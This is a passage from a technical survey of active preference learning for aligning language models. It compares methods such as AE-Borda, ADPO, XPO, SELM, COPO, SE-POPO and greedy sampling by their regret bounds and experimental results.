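| 1 | A | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | B | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | C | 40% | 75% |
| 2 | D | 45% | 65% |

1. For each prompt, take the highest upper bound (the optimistic value) and subtract the highest lower bound (the pessimistic value). Prompt 1 gives 80 − 70 = 10 points, and prompt 2 gives 75 − 45 = 30 points.
2. Choose the prompt with the widest gap, here prompt 2.
3. Choose the response to it with the highest upper bound, here C.
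4. Compare this response with a random opponent.

B has the widest interval in the table, but the learner ignores it because B cannot be better than A. When the budget runs out, the learner returns a pessimistic policy, which answers each prompt with the response that has had the highest lower bound at any point. If the learner stopped now, that policy would choose A and D.

Step 2 is what allows a guarantee for every prompt. The policy's shortfall in Borda score on any prompt is at most the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values. The learner always asks about the prompt with the widest gap, so once that gap is small, the gaps on all the other prompts are small too. Mehta and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the shortfall in reward on the worst prompt is with high probability at most of order

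$$\frac{L\, d \log T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The constant $L$ comes from the assumption that a gap in reward always produces a gap in Borda score at least $1/L$ times as large. The proof also assumes that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same family of smooth functions, with a known limit on how sharply they can vary. Das and colleagues object that this second assumption fails in general, because the sigmoid makes the Borda score nonlinear even when the reward is linear. Mehta and colleagues concede that the assumption is stronger than usual. When they checked it on random reward functions, the Borda score was nearly always smoother than the reward, except in the simplest case, with a single prompt and one-dimensional responses. According to Das and colleagues, the AE-Borda bound also grows in proportion to $\kappa$, while theirs grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

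AE-Borda is a method for pure exploration, rather than for balancing exploration and exploitation. It chooses responses optimistically, as UCB does, but it does so to direct labels to responses that might turn out to be the best. Its guarantee concerns only the final policy, and its cumulative regret would be poor because half the responses it shows are random.

Comparing against a random answer is also the method's weakness. Das and colleagues note that a sensible answer nearly always beats a random one, so the label provides little information.

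In a synthetic experiment with 500 comparisons, Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda against a version that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random. AE-Borda had lower regret on both the median and the worst prompt. This is the paper's clearest evidence that choosing prompts helps, although each prompt and response was a single number.

### AE-Borda with language models

A random sequence of tokens is gibberish, so the version for language models draws the opponent from the supervised policy instead. It trains the policy with DPO and estimates uncertainty with dropout. In each round, the learner considers 96 prompts and keeps the 32 with the widest gap between optimistic and pessimistic values. For each, it pairs the current policy's most promising response with a random one from the supervised policy.

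Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. The datasets were HH, Stanford's collection of Reddit answers, 28,000 requests for haikus and 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses. The researchers measured progress every 2,048 or 4,096 labels, mostly by how often GPT-4o chose the policy's responses over those of the initial supervised policy.

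They report that their methods improve performance by over 13% relative to the baselines when labels are limited. A relative gain of 13% would raise a win rate of 50% to 56.5%. The advantage appeared mainly late in training, and the results were noisy because they could run each experiment only a few times. The only baseline in these experiments was DPO on random prompts with random responses. AE-Borda chooses both the prompt and one of the responses, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the prompts.

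On the quiz questions, the rater preferred a correct answer to an empty response and an empty response to a wrong answer, so a good policy would give an empty response whenever its answer would be wrong. The policies did not learn more facts, but training with AE-Borda made them do this more often, though still rarely.

Another set of experiments trained a Llama-7B model using existing pairs and up to 100,000 labels. Here the learner computed the optimistic and pessimistic values from the rewards, because the Borda version does not work when the supervised policy has already been trained on the winning responses. Late in training, this variant did better than random selection and better than choosing the prompts with the most variable response probabilities. These results were also noisy, but they fit the idea that a learner should choose prompts where the best response is uncertain, rather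 than prompts with uncertainty of any kind.

### Optimal experimental design

APO picks one query at a time. Statisticians have long studied a related problem, *optimal experimental design*, which is to divide a whole budget among the possible measurements. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to a pair with feature difference $z$. The *information matrix* is

$$H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, \sigma'(z^\top\theta)\, z z^\top,$$

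where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid, equal to $p(1-p)$. Multiplied by the number of labels, it is the matrix behind the covariance-based uncertainty, without the term for prior beliefs. There are two standard ways to choose the shares. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of $H$, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest value of $z^\top H^{-1} z$ over all pairs, so that the least certain prediction is as certain as possible.

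Suppose we have 100 labels to divide between two kinds of pair, one differing only in length and the other only in politeness, and treat every $\sigma'$ as 1. If 99 labels go to length and one to politeness, the determinant (computed from label counts) is 99 and the largest variance is 1. An even split raises the determinant to 2,500 and lowers the largest variance to 0.02, so it is better by both criteria.

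Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both criteria are wrong for preferences, because they consider only how wide the uncertainty about a reward gap is and ignore where it lies. If a gap is somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, we already know which response is better. If it is between −0.2 and 0.4, we don't, although the range is less than a third as wide. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty of each pair by its true reward gap and choose the shares that minimise the largest ratio:

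$$\min_\lambda\, \max_z\, \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}}{|z^\top\theta|}.$$

The true gaps are unknown, so their algorithm estimates them in rounds, starting with a G-optimal design. Each later round doubles the target precision and sets aside the pairs whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. When no pairs are left, the algorithm repeats all the queries from these later rounds and fits the final reward model only to the new labels, because the confidence bound in the proof doesn't hold for queries that depend on earlier answers.

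The guarantee is *instance-dependent*, meaning that the number of labels depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. The leading term is proportional to the square of the minimised ratio. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for every reliable algorithm, which differs from their leading term by a constant factor and logarithmic factors. The constant is about 1.2 if no true gap exceeds 2 and about 19 if gaps reach 5.

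The remaining terms are large. For the synthetic test, which had 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the opening phase alone requires over three million labels. The version used in the experiment spent 75 labels on that phase. At total budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, it declared more pairs settled than five other methods did. But the criterion for "settled" was essentially the one the algorithm was designed to meet, and it did not measure whether the predicted winners were correct.

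Their simpler greedy rule is more practical. It asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$(\text{uncertainty of the gap}) - |\text{estimated gap}|,$$

which is positive only while the better response is in doubt. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different quality, 99 of them with a reward gap of 1 and the last with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels to settle every pair, because it keeps asking about all of them until the last one is clear. The greedy rule needs $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

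Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on HH with a frozen Gemma 2 model and a linear reward head, averaging over 50 runs. The greedy rule led to more accurate preference predictions than random choice, APO, a D-optimal rule and two others. The D-optimal rule did well early and then stalled. A rule that always asks about the smallest estimated gap started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the reward heads to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The greedy rule's picks did better when rated by two larger reward models, but some differences were within the margin of error, and the advantage over the D-optimal rule was small.

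The objective is debatable because it requires the reward model to rank every pair correctly. In the example with 100 pairs, about half the labels go to a single pair on which a mistake would reduce reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also rank mediocre responses correctly, not just identify the best one. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy may write many mediocre responses before it writes good ones, but much less for a system that only returns the highest-scoring response. Near-ties are also poor training data if DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs.

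All these guarantees assume that the reward is linear in fixed features or belongs to a known family of smooth functions. *Neural dueling bandits* drop this assumption and predict the reward with a neural network. One example, the gradient-based method of Lin and colleagues, ranks the candidate pairs for all prompts in a single list, so it chooses prompts and responses together.

### Preference variance

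Guo and colleagues select prompts by their *preference variance*, without estimating epistemic uncertainty. They sample several responses to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model, compute the winning probability for every pair, and take the variance of these probabilities. Four responses with rewards of 2, 2, −2 and −2 have a preference variance of about 0.155, while four with rewards of 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9 have one of about 0.0004.

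For DPO, Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the training step from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, with both computed from the policy's implicit rewards. So a prompt with almost no variance cannot change the policy much. The cube root makes the limit loose. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of about 370, but the limit falls by a factor of only seven. High variance also doesn't guarantee that the step will be large or useful.

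In their experiments, prompts with high variance produced better policies than random prompts did. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of them. The method is closer to rules that select for a large gap in quality than to rules that select for uncertainty, because a prompt can score highly even if the reward model has nothing left to learn about it. It also needs a reward model before the developer has bought any labels. Reward models with one or three billion parameters were good enough, but training them still required preference data.

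Another rule, from Muldrew and colleagues, is to favor prompts for which the policy's predictions have high entropy. We compare this rule with random selection when we examine how many labels these methods save.

### Skipping the query

The learner can also let prompts arrive in any order and decide each time whether to request a label. This suits a chat service, which cannot choose what its users ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) proposes an algorithm that picks a response optimistically, pairs it with a random one, and computes the covariance-based uncertainty of the comparison. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the algorithm redraws the first response from its current policy and asks the rater. Otherwise it shows the responses without asking and leaves the policy unchanged.

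They count regret and queries separately. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any worse one, over all prompts. For linear rewards with $d$ features, and leaving out logarithms,

$$\text{cumulative regret} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{number of queries} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Neither bound grows with the number of prompts. The threshold is low enough that, whenever the learner skips a query, its error in estimating the reward gap must be smaller than $\Delta$. The response it picked is then the best one and adds no regret. All the regret comes from the rounds in which it asks, and the number of these is limited. (The regret here counts only the first response of each pair, on the grounds that users will take the better one.)

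The learner has to know $\Delta$ to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if $\Delta$ is unknown, but with real raters each attempt could use up labels. Language models also produce many near-ties, so $\Delta$ may be tiny. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound on the number of queries is $10{,}000\,d^2$.

Their practical method, *active direct preference optimization* (ADPO), replaces the covariance-based uncertainty with the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. When the difference is large, the policy is confident about the winner, so ADPO skips the rater and trains on the policy's own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*. (The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, but the explanation and results fit only this version.) With their threshold of 1.5, ADPO uses a pseudo-label whenever the policy gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning.

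This rule measures confidence with a single score, so it can't detect when a policy is confident but wrong. The learner then never queries for a label, and the pseudo-label reinforces the mistake. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not apply to ADPO.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 labelled pairs available, and scored the results on six standard benchmarks.

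| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO did better than DPO with about half the labels, as Ji and colleagues conclude, but DPO lost only 0.06 points when training stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving was available without any selection. ADPO's lead also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 45.5 and DPO 41.9. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, ADPO was about 0.3 points behind DPO, and it scored lower than the supervised model on a broad test of knowledge.

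In the last row of the table, ADPO without pseudo-labels used more labels than the early-stopped DPO and scored slightly lower. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the policy's own predictions rather than from the choice of which queries to skip. Testing this would require collecting 32,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs and using pseudo-labels for the rest, a comparison that Ji and colleagues do not report.

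## Optimistic training and the case for greedy sampling

The methods so far explore by choosing which prompts or response pairs to send to the rater. A learner can instead explore through training, by changing the loss so that the policy starts to write unfamiliar responses, then sending the rater ordinary samples from that policy. This requires no ensemble or search through candidate pairs.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

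*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of online DPO. Online DPO repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, asks the rater to compare them, and retrains with the DPO loss, so it may never see the best response if the reference policy hardly ever generates it. The paper gives an example with only two possible responses in which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. That is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta = 0.01$ but only six when $\beta = 0.05$, so the result matters mainly when the KL penalty is very weak.

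Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising this term lowers the probability of responses that the starting model already writes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

The term comes from *optimism*, the principle behind UCB. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, an optimistic learner acts on the one that promises the most. If the promise is true, the policy earns a high reward. If it is false, the next labels correct it. In DPO each policy corresponds to a reward function, so we need to work out how much a given policy promises. Averaging DPO's equation for the reward over responses from the reference gives

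$$\beta \log Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The left side is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach on this prompt if $r$ is the true reward. Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, so we can set the average reward of the reference's responses to zero. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is fixed, training can then change only the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$. This term grows as the policy gives less probability to the reference's responses, so a policy that moves away from the reference implies a higher maximum value.

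For example, suppose the reference policy writes response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time. In the first few rounds, the learner will probably compare A only with itself. The DPO loss on such a pair is 0.69 for every policy, so DPO does not change the policy. The average log probability in the new term falls from −0.06 to −0.69 if the policy moves to an even split, so XPO shifts the policy toward B. If B then keeps losing, the DPO loss outweighs the new term and the policy returns to A.

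With real text, the term lowers the probability of familiar responses but does not determine which responses gain that probability. Some of it may go to nonsense, so $\alpha$ has to be small.

XPO also changes the pair by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when $\beta$ is small.

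### The guarantee and its coverage condition

After $T$ labels, XPO returns the best policy from all its rounds, which the developer can identify with validation data. With high probability, this policy's shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is at most of order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms of $T$. Here $R$ is the range of the rewards, $V$ is a limit on the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers. The remaining quantity is the *coverability* coefficient,

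$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well a single fixed distribution $\mu$ could cover every response the policies might write. With two possible responses, an even split covers both, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2. Earlier guarantees for passive methods use the reference policy in place of the best $\mu$. If the reference policy writes B once in a million attempts, their coefficient can reach a million, while $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is still at most 2.

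For a language model, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is hard to assess. Xie and colleagues give one general upper bound, the number of possible texts, which is far too large to be useful, but the coefficient is much smaller when the policies resemble one another. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The new term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when XPO should be most useful.

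They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a preference model as the rater. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's responses beat a fixed set of responses, the final length-corrected win rate was 29.4% for XPO and 27.3% for the same procedure without the new term. They warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change win rates by three or four points, so this difference could be noise. Liu and colleagues later included XPO in their comparison, which we cover with the other experiments.

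### Self-exploration and counting

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, independently derived the same term. They begin with a reward model that should fit the labels and also give some response a high reward, then eliminate the reward model as DPO does. The practical version of their method, SELM, differs from XPO mainly by replacing the reference with the latest policy after every round. The term therefore moves probability away from the previous policy's responses instead of the original model's.

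They argue that the term steers the policy toward responses with high implicit rewards. A high implicit reward is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because training can raise a response's implicit reward even if no rater has seen a similar response.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a different term. Their method, COPO, minimises

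$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the response has already appeared. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is 1 for a new response and 0.1 for one that has appeared 99 times. If every prompt and response has a feature of its own, this bonus is the covariance-based uncertainty in another form.

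Hardly any response appears twice, so COPO estimates the count by training a small network on coin flips. Each time a response appears, the learner flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the result from the language model's internal representation of the response. The best prediction is the average of the flips. Its expected square is 1 after one flip and 1/100 after 100 flips, so the squared prediction estimates $1/N$, where $N$ is the count. Similar responses have similar representations, so they share a count.

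Both methods used the same set-up, with three rounds on the UltraFeedback prompts and a small reward model as the rater. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| SELM | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| COPO | 26.4% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report that SELM gains 16.24 points over the supervised model. Its gain over DPO is about two points and appears only in the last round, as we would expect if exploration had gradually improved the data.

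COPO was already six points ahead after round 1, when the starting model had written all the new responses and the bonus had not yet affected the data. Most of its lead must therefore come from the new loss's effect on training or from some other difference between the runs. COPO's responses also became longer in the last round, which Bai and colleagues suspect is a side effect of rewarding novelty.

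### Why the bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

Because XPO's guarantee contains the factor $e^{2R}$, the number of labels it requires for a given accuracy grows at least as fast as $e^{4R}$. Increasing $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies $e^{4R}$ by about nine million, yet a range of 5 only means that the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. The bounds for SELM and COPO also grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

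The cause is the flat end of the sigmoid. If the reward gap between two responses is 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if the gap is 11, about once in 60,000. A learner can't distinguish the two cases from 1,000 straight wins by the better response. The proofs convert an error in the predicted preference into an error in the reward by dividing by the slope of the sigmoid, which is about $e^{-R}$ at the largest gap.

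*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a weakness of the algorithms, not just of the proofs. XPO always compares the policy's responses with the reference's. Once the policy is much better, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer show how it could improve.

They tested this idea by running DPO in rounds with two kinds of opponent. When both responses came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one came from the reference, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. (They describe a much larger difference in average reward, but two of the printed rewards contradict the text and seem to be swapped.)

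### Replacing the opponent

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent in stages.

1. Use the reference as the first opponent.
2. For many rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. Train on the DPO loss plus a bonus for the policy's predicted chance of beating the opponent.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent, and return to step 2.

The bonus is based on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so it barely grows when a policy assigns an even higher reward to a response that already wins.

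A simplified example shows why the stages help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10 and the opponent's response has a reward of 0. Suppose also that each stage finds a response whose chance of beating the opponent is within 5 percentage points of the best response's chance. The best response wins almost 100% of the time, so the first stage finds a response that wins about 95% of the time and has a reward of about 2.9. That response becomes the next opponent, and the following stages reach rewards of about 5.9, 8.5 and 9.7. To reach 9.7 in one stage against the original opponent, the learner would have to detect a difference of 0.0016 percentage points.

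The number of stages only has to grow in proportion to $R$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers and $d$ is the number of features. The shortfall here is in plain reward, without a KL penalty. The main version of the theorem assumes that the preference probability is linear in known features of the pair, that $\beta$ shrinks as labels accumulate, and that the best policy has a limited KL divergence from the reference. At $R = 10$, $R^7$ is ten million, compared with about $2\times10^{17}$ for $e^{4R}$.

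The practical gain was much smaller. Chen and colleagues dropped part of the bonus because it required slow sampling during training. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, judged by the same preference model, SE-POPO's win rate after three rounds was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. SE-POPO had a larger lead on AlpacaEval 2.0, but they say that such public benchmarks are not very informative because their judge differs from the rater used in training.

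### Greedy sampling

An optimistic learner needs extra machinery to find responses that the reference policy rarely produces. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can do without this machinery if its actual objective is the KL-penalised one. The algorithm fits a reward model to the labels so far, computes the best policy for that model under the penalty, and compares a response from this policy with one from the reference. This is close to XPO with $\alpha = 0$. "Greedy" means that the learner uses its current estimate as it is, though it still samples responses at random from the policy.

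For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the cumulative KL-regularised regret after $T$ labels is, with high probability, at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(N T),$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers and $d$ measures how often new comparisons can surprise it. They prove a bound of the same form for preferences that need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

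The reason lies in the formula for the optimal policy from which DPO is derived,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the numerator lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ is the average of that numerator over the reference's responses, so it lies in the same range, and the ratio lies between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$. The same limits apply to the best policy for any reward function the learner might estimate. Unlucky early data can't make the learner stop sampling a good response, because every policy it uses gives each response at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times its reference probability.

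With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the largest possible ratio is $e$, or about 2.7, so a response that the reference generates 1% of the time makes up at most 2.7% of the optimal policy's output. With $\beta = 0.1$, the largest ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The penalty also explains why the regret grows like $\log T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$. Without it, a small error in the estimated reward can make the learner switch to the wrong response, so the bound on each round's loss is proportional to the error, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$. With it, the policy changes smoothly with the reward and the objective is almost flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error, or roughly $1/t$. Over 10,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds up to about 200 and $1/t$ to about 10.

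### When regularisation is weak

The two cases differ in whether the learner has to find rare responses. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy generates the rewarded one once in 22,000 attempts.

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| How often the optimal policy writes the good response | Once in 8,100 | Half the time |
| Loss in the KL-penalised objective if the learner never finds it | 0.00008 | 0.07 |

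Greedy sampling succeeds under strong regularisation partly because finding the response barely improves the objective. When regularisation is weak, finding it matters, but the learner may need thousands of labels before it sees the response once.

This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can fail. They showed that passive learning can take a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$, and the greedy bound contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. If we compare only the exponential factors and the powers of $T$, ignoring logarithms, then at $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the greedy bound on average regret drops below XPO's only after about nine million labels. At $\beta = 1$, it is lower from the start. The omitted factors, especially $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, could change this greatly.

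Wu and colleagues also give a bound with explicit constants for offline collection. If both responses come from the reference, the number of labels that guarantees a KL-regularised shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The part that depends on $\beta$ is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. At the smaller value, the bound gives no assurance for any realistic budget.

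Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also makes the problem look easier than it usually is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response then beats the worst at most 73% of the time. A 95% win rate requires an $R$ of about 2.9, which makes the largest ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ about six trillion.

We also cannot get a useful guarantee about plain reward by making $\beta$ tiny. The KL-penalised optimum falls short of the best response's reward by at most $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference's probability of writing that response. For the response that appears once in 22,000 attempts, lowering this bound to 0.1 requires $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ about $10^{43}$.

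The simulations of Wu and colleagues used six possible responses, simple linear preferences and $\beta = 1$, so they do not cover this difficult case. Greedy sampling had slightly more cumulative regret than the optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. This supports the theorem when regularisation is strong. It may also be one reason why random selection is hard to beat in experiments with language models.

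### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even $\log T$ regret makes greedy methods look slower than they are, because keeping KL-regularised regret low requires the whole policy to be right. A developer who uses the reward model to pick one response needs only its top choice to be right. Kang calls the loss from that choice *temperature-zero regret*.

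Suppose a prompt has two responses with true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy generates each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal KL-regularised policy generates the better response 73% of the time. If a reward model estimates the rewards as 0.8 and 0, the resulting policy generates the better response 69% of the time. We can judge this result in three ways.

- The KL-regularised regret is 0.004, because the policy is close to the ideal one.
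- The shortfall in plain reward against the best response is 0.31. Most of it, 0.27, would remain even with a perfect reward model.
- The temperature-zero regret is 0, because the reward model ranks the better response first.

Kang proves that the expected temperature-zero regret of greedy online learning, summed over all rounds, stays below a constant however long learning continues. For offline data from the reference, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels. This does not conflict with the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, because Kang does not count the loss from the responses shown to raters.

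The proof assumes that, for every prompt and every reward function the learner considers, the best response leads all the others by at least a fixed margin. Once the estimated rewards are within half that margin of the truth, the top choice is correct and the regret is zero. The chance of a larger error shrinks exponentially over the rounds, so the expected total regret is finite. For example, if the chance of a wrong choice in round $t$ were $0.99^t$, the learner would make fewer than 100 wrong choices on average.

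This assumption is less plausible when responses are nearly tied, and Kang suggests applying it to responses that differ enough for users to notice. The analysis also relies on a bound on the probability ratio. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, this bound is $e^{2B/\beta}$, so we should expect a large constant when regularisation is weak.

Temperature-zero regret also assumes a search over every response the reference model could write, so it does not account for the risk that the best response is missing from the candidates.

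### What each theorem bounds

The next table leaves out most constants and logarithms. In it, $d$ is the complexity of the learning problem, which the papers define differently, and $B$ bounds the size of the reward weights in COPO and the rewards in Kang's analysis.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | KL-regularised shortfall of the best policy in the run | $e^{2R}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}/T}$ |
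| SELM | Cumulative KL-regularised regret | $e^{R}\sqrt{dT}$ |
| COPO | Cumulative KL-regularised regret | $e^{B}d\sqrt{T}$ |
| SE-POPO | Shortfall in plain reward of the final policy | $\sqrt{dR^7/T}$ |
| Greedy, online (Wu and colleagues) | Cumulative KL-regularised regret | $e^{1/\beta}d\log T$ |
| Greedy, offline (Wu and colleagues) | KL-regularised shortfall of the final policy | $e^{2/\beta}/(\beta T)$ |
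| Greedy, online (Kang) | Cumulative shortfall of the top-ranked response | A constant |
| Greedy, offline (Kang) | Expected shortfall of the top-ranked response | $e^{-cT}$ for some $c>0$ |

The $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ bounds therefore can't be ranked by rate alone, because they are measured against different targets. SE-POPO's guarantee is relative to the best available reward, while the greedy policy may converge quickly to a target whose reward is well below that.

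The cumulative bound for greedy sampling also differs from the cumulative regret of a preference query, which averages over both responses, because Wu and colleagues count only the response from the learned policy. The other response comes from the reference policy, which never improves, so its regret grows linearly in $T$. A chat service that showed users both responses would therefore not get logarithmic regret from this algorithm.

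## Experiments that compare the two kinds of rule

The proofs don't establish which selection rule works best for a real language model. To find out, researchers have to run several rules in one system, with the same prompts, rater and training method. Three projects have done this with both rules that aim for low cumulative regret, such as double Thompson sampling, and rules for pure exploration, such as infomax, but their rankings conflict.

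### Picking the best of 100 responses

The earliest of the three, by Dwaracherla and colleagues, drew all its responses from an unchanged Gemini Nano. In each round, the learner received 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, chose two of 100 candidate responses to each, collected one label per pair and updated its reward model. The simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, correctly predicted about 75% of human choices on held-out Anthropic data. The researchers made the rater larger than the learner's model because human preferences may be more complex than the learner can represent.

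The test of the learner's reward model used 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the system returned the response that the reward model scored highest out of 100. The win rate is the rater's probability of preferring that response to a single ordinary one from Gemini Nano, averaged over the prompts. Every rule was run with five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that passive sampling reached after 30,000.

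Poor tuning probably doesn't explain infomax's decline, because the researchers tuned each rule separately. More training steps per round helped infomax, while the other rules began to overfit. However, the printed version of infomax computes a preference probability by dividing one raw reward by the sum of two, which is not the Bradley-Terry formula and can give negative numbers. This is probably a notation error, but if the code used the same formula, the comparison was unfair to infomax.

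Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept seeking information that did not help find good responses. Label storage may also have contributed, because the learner trained only on its latest 3,200 labels, or 8% of the total after 40,000 queries. If infomax used those labels on poor responses, the reward model may have become worse at ranking good responses that it had once ranked correctly. The experiments do not test either explanation.

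The researchers also noticed that the advantage of double Thompson sampling over the other rules seemed to grow with the number of labels. They speculate that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, though they admit that their plots are not conclusive. All their win-rate curves were levelling off, and near a plateau even a small lead in win rate corresponds to a large number of labels. We therefore can't infer much from the growing advantage about what would happen with a larger model and far more data.

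### SEA and a policy that keeps changing

Liu and colleagues' system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), updates the policy as the labels arrive. They started with three Pythia models, of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, which other researchers had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The budget was 50,000 queries. For each prompt, the current policy generated 20 candidate summaries and the learner chose two of them with the mixed rule. After every batch of 128 prompts, the learner updated the policy and a reward model with 20 heads on a small frozen transformer.

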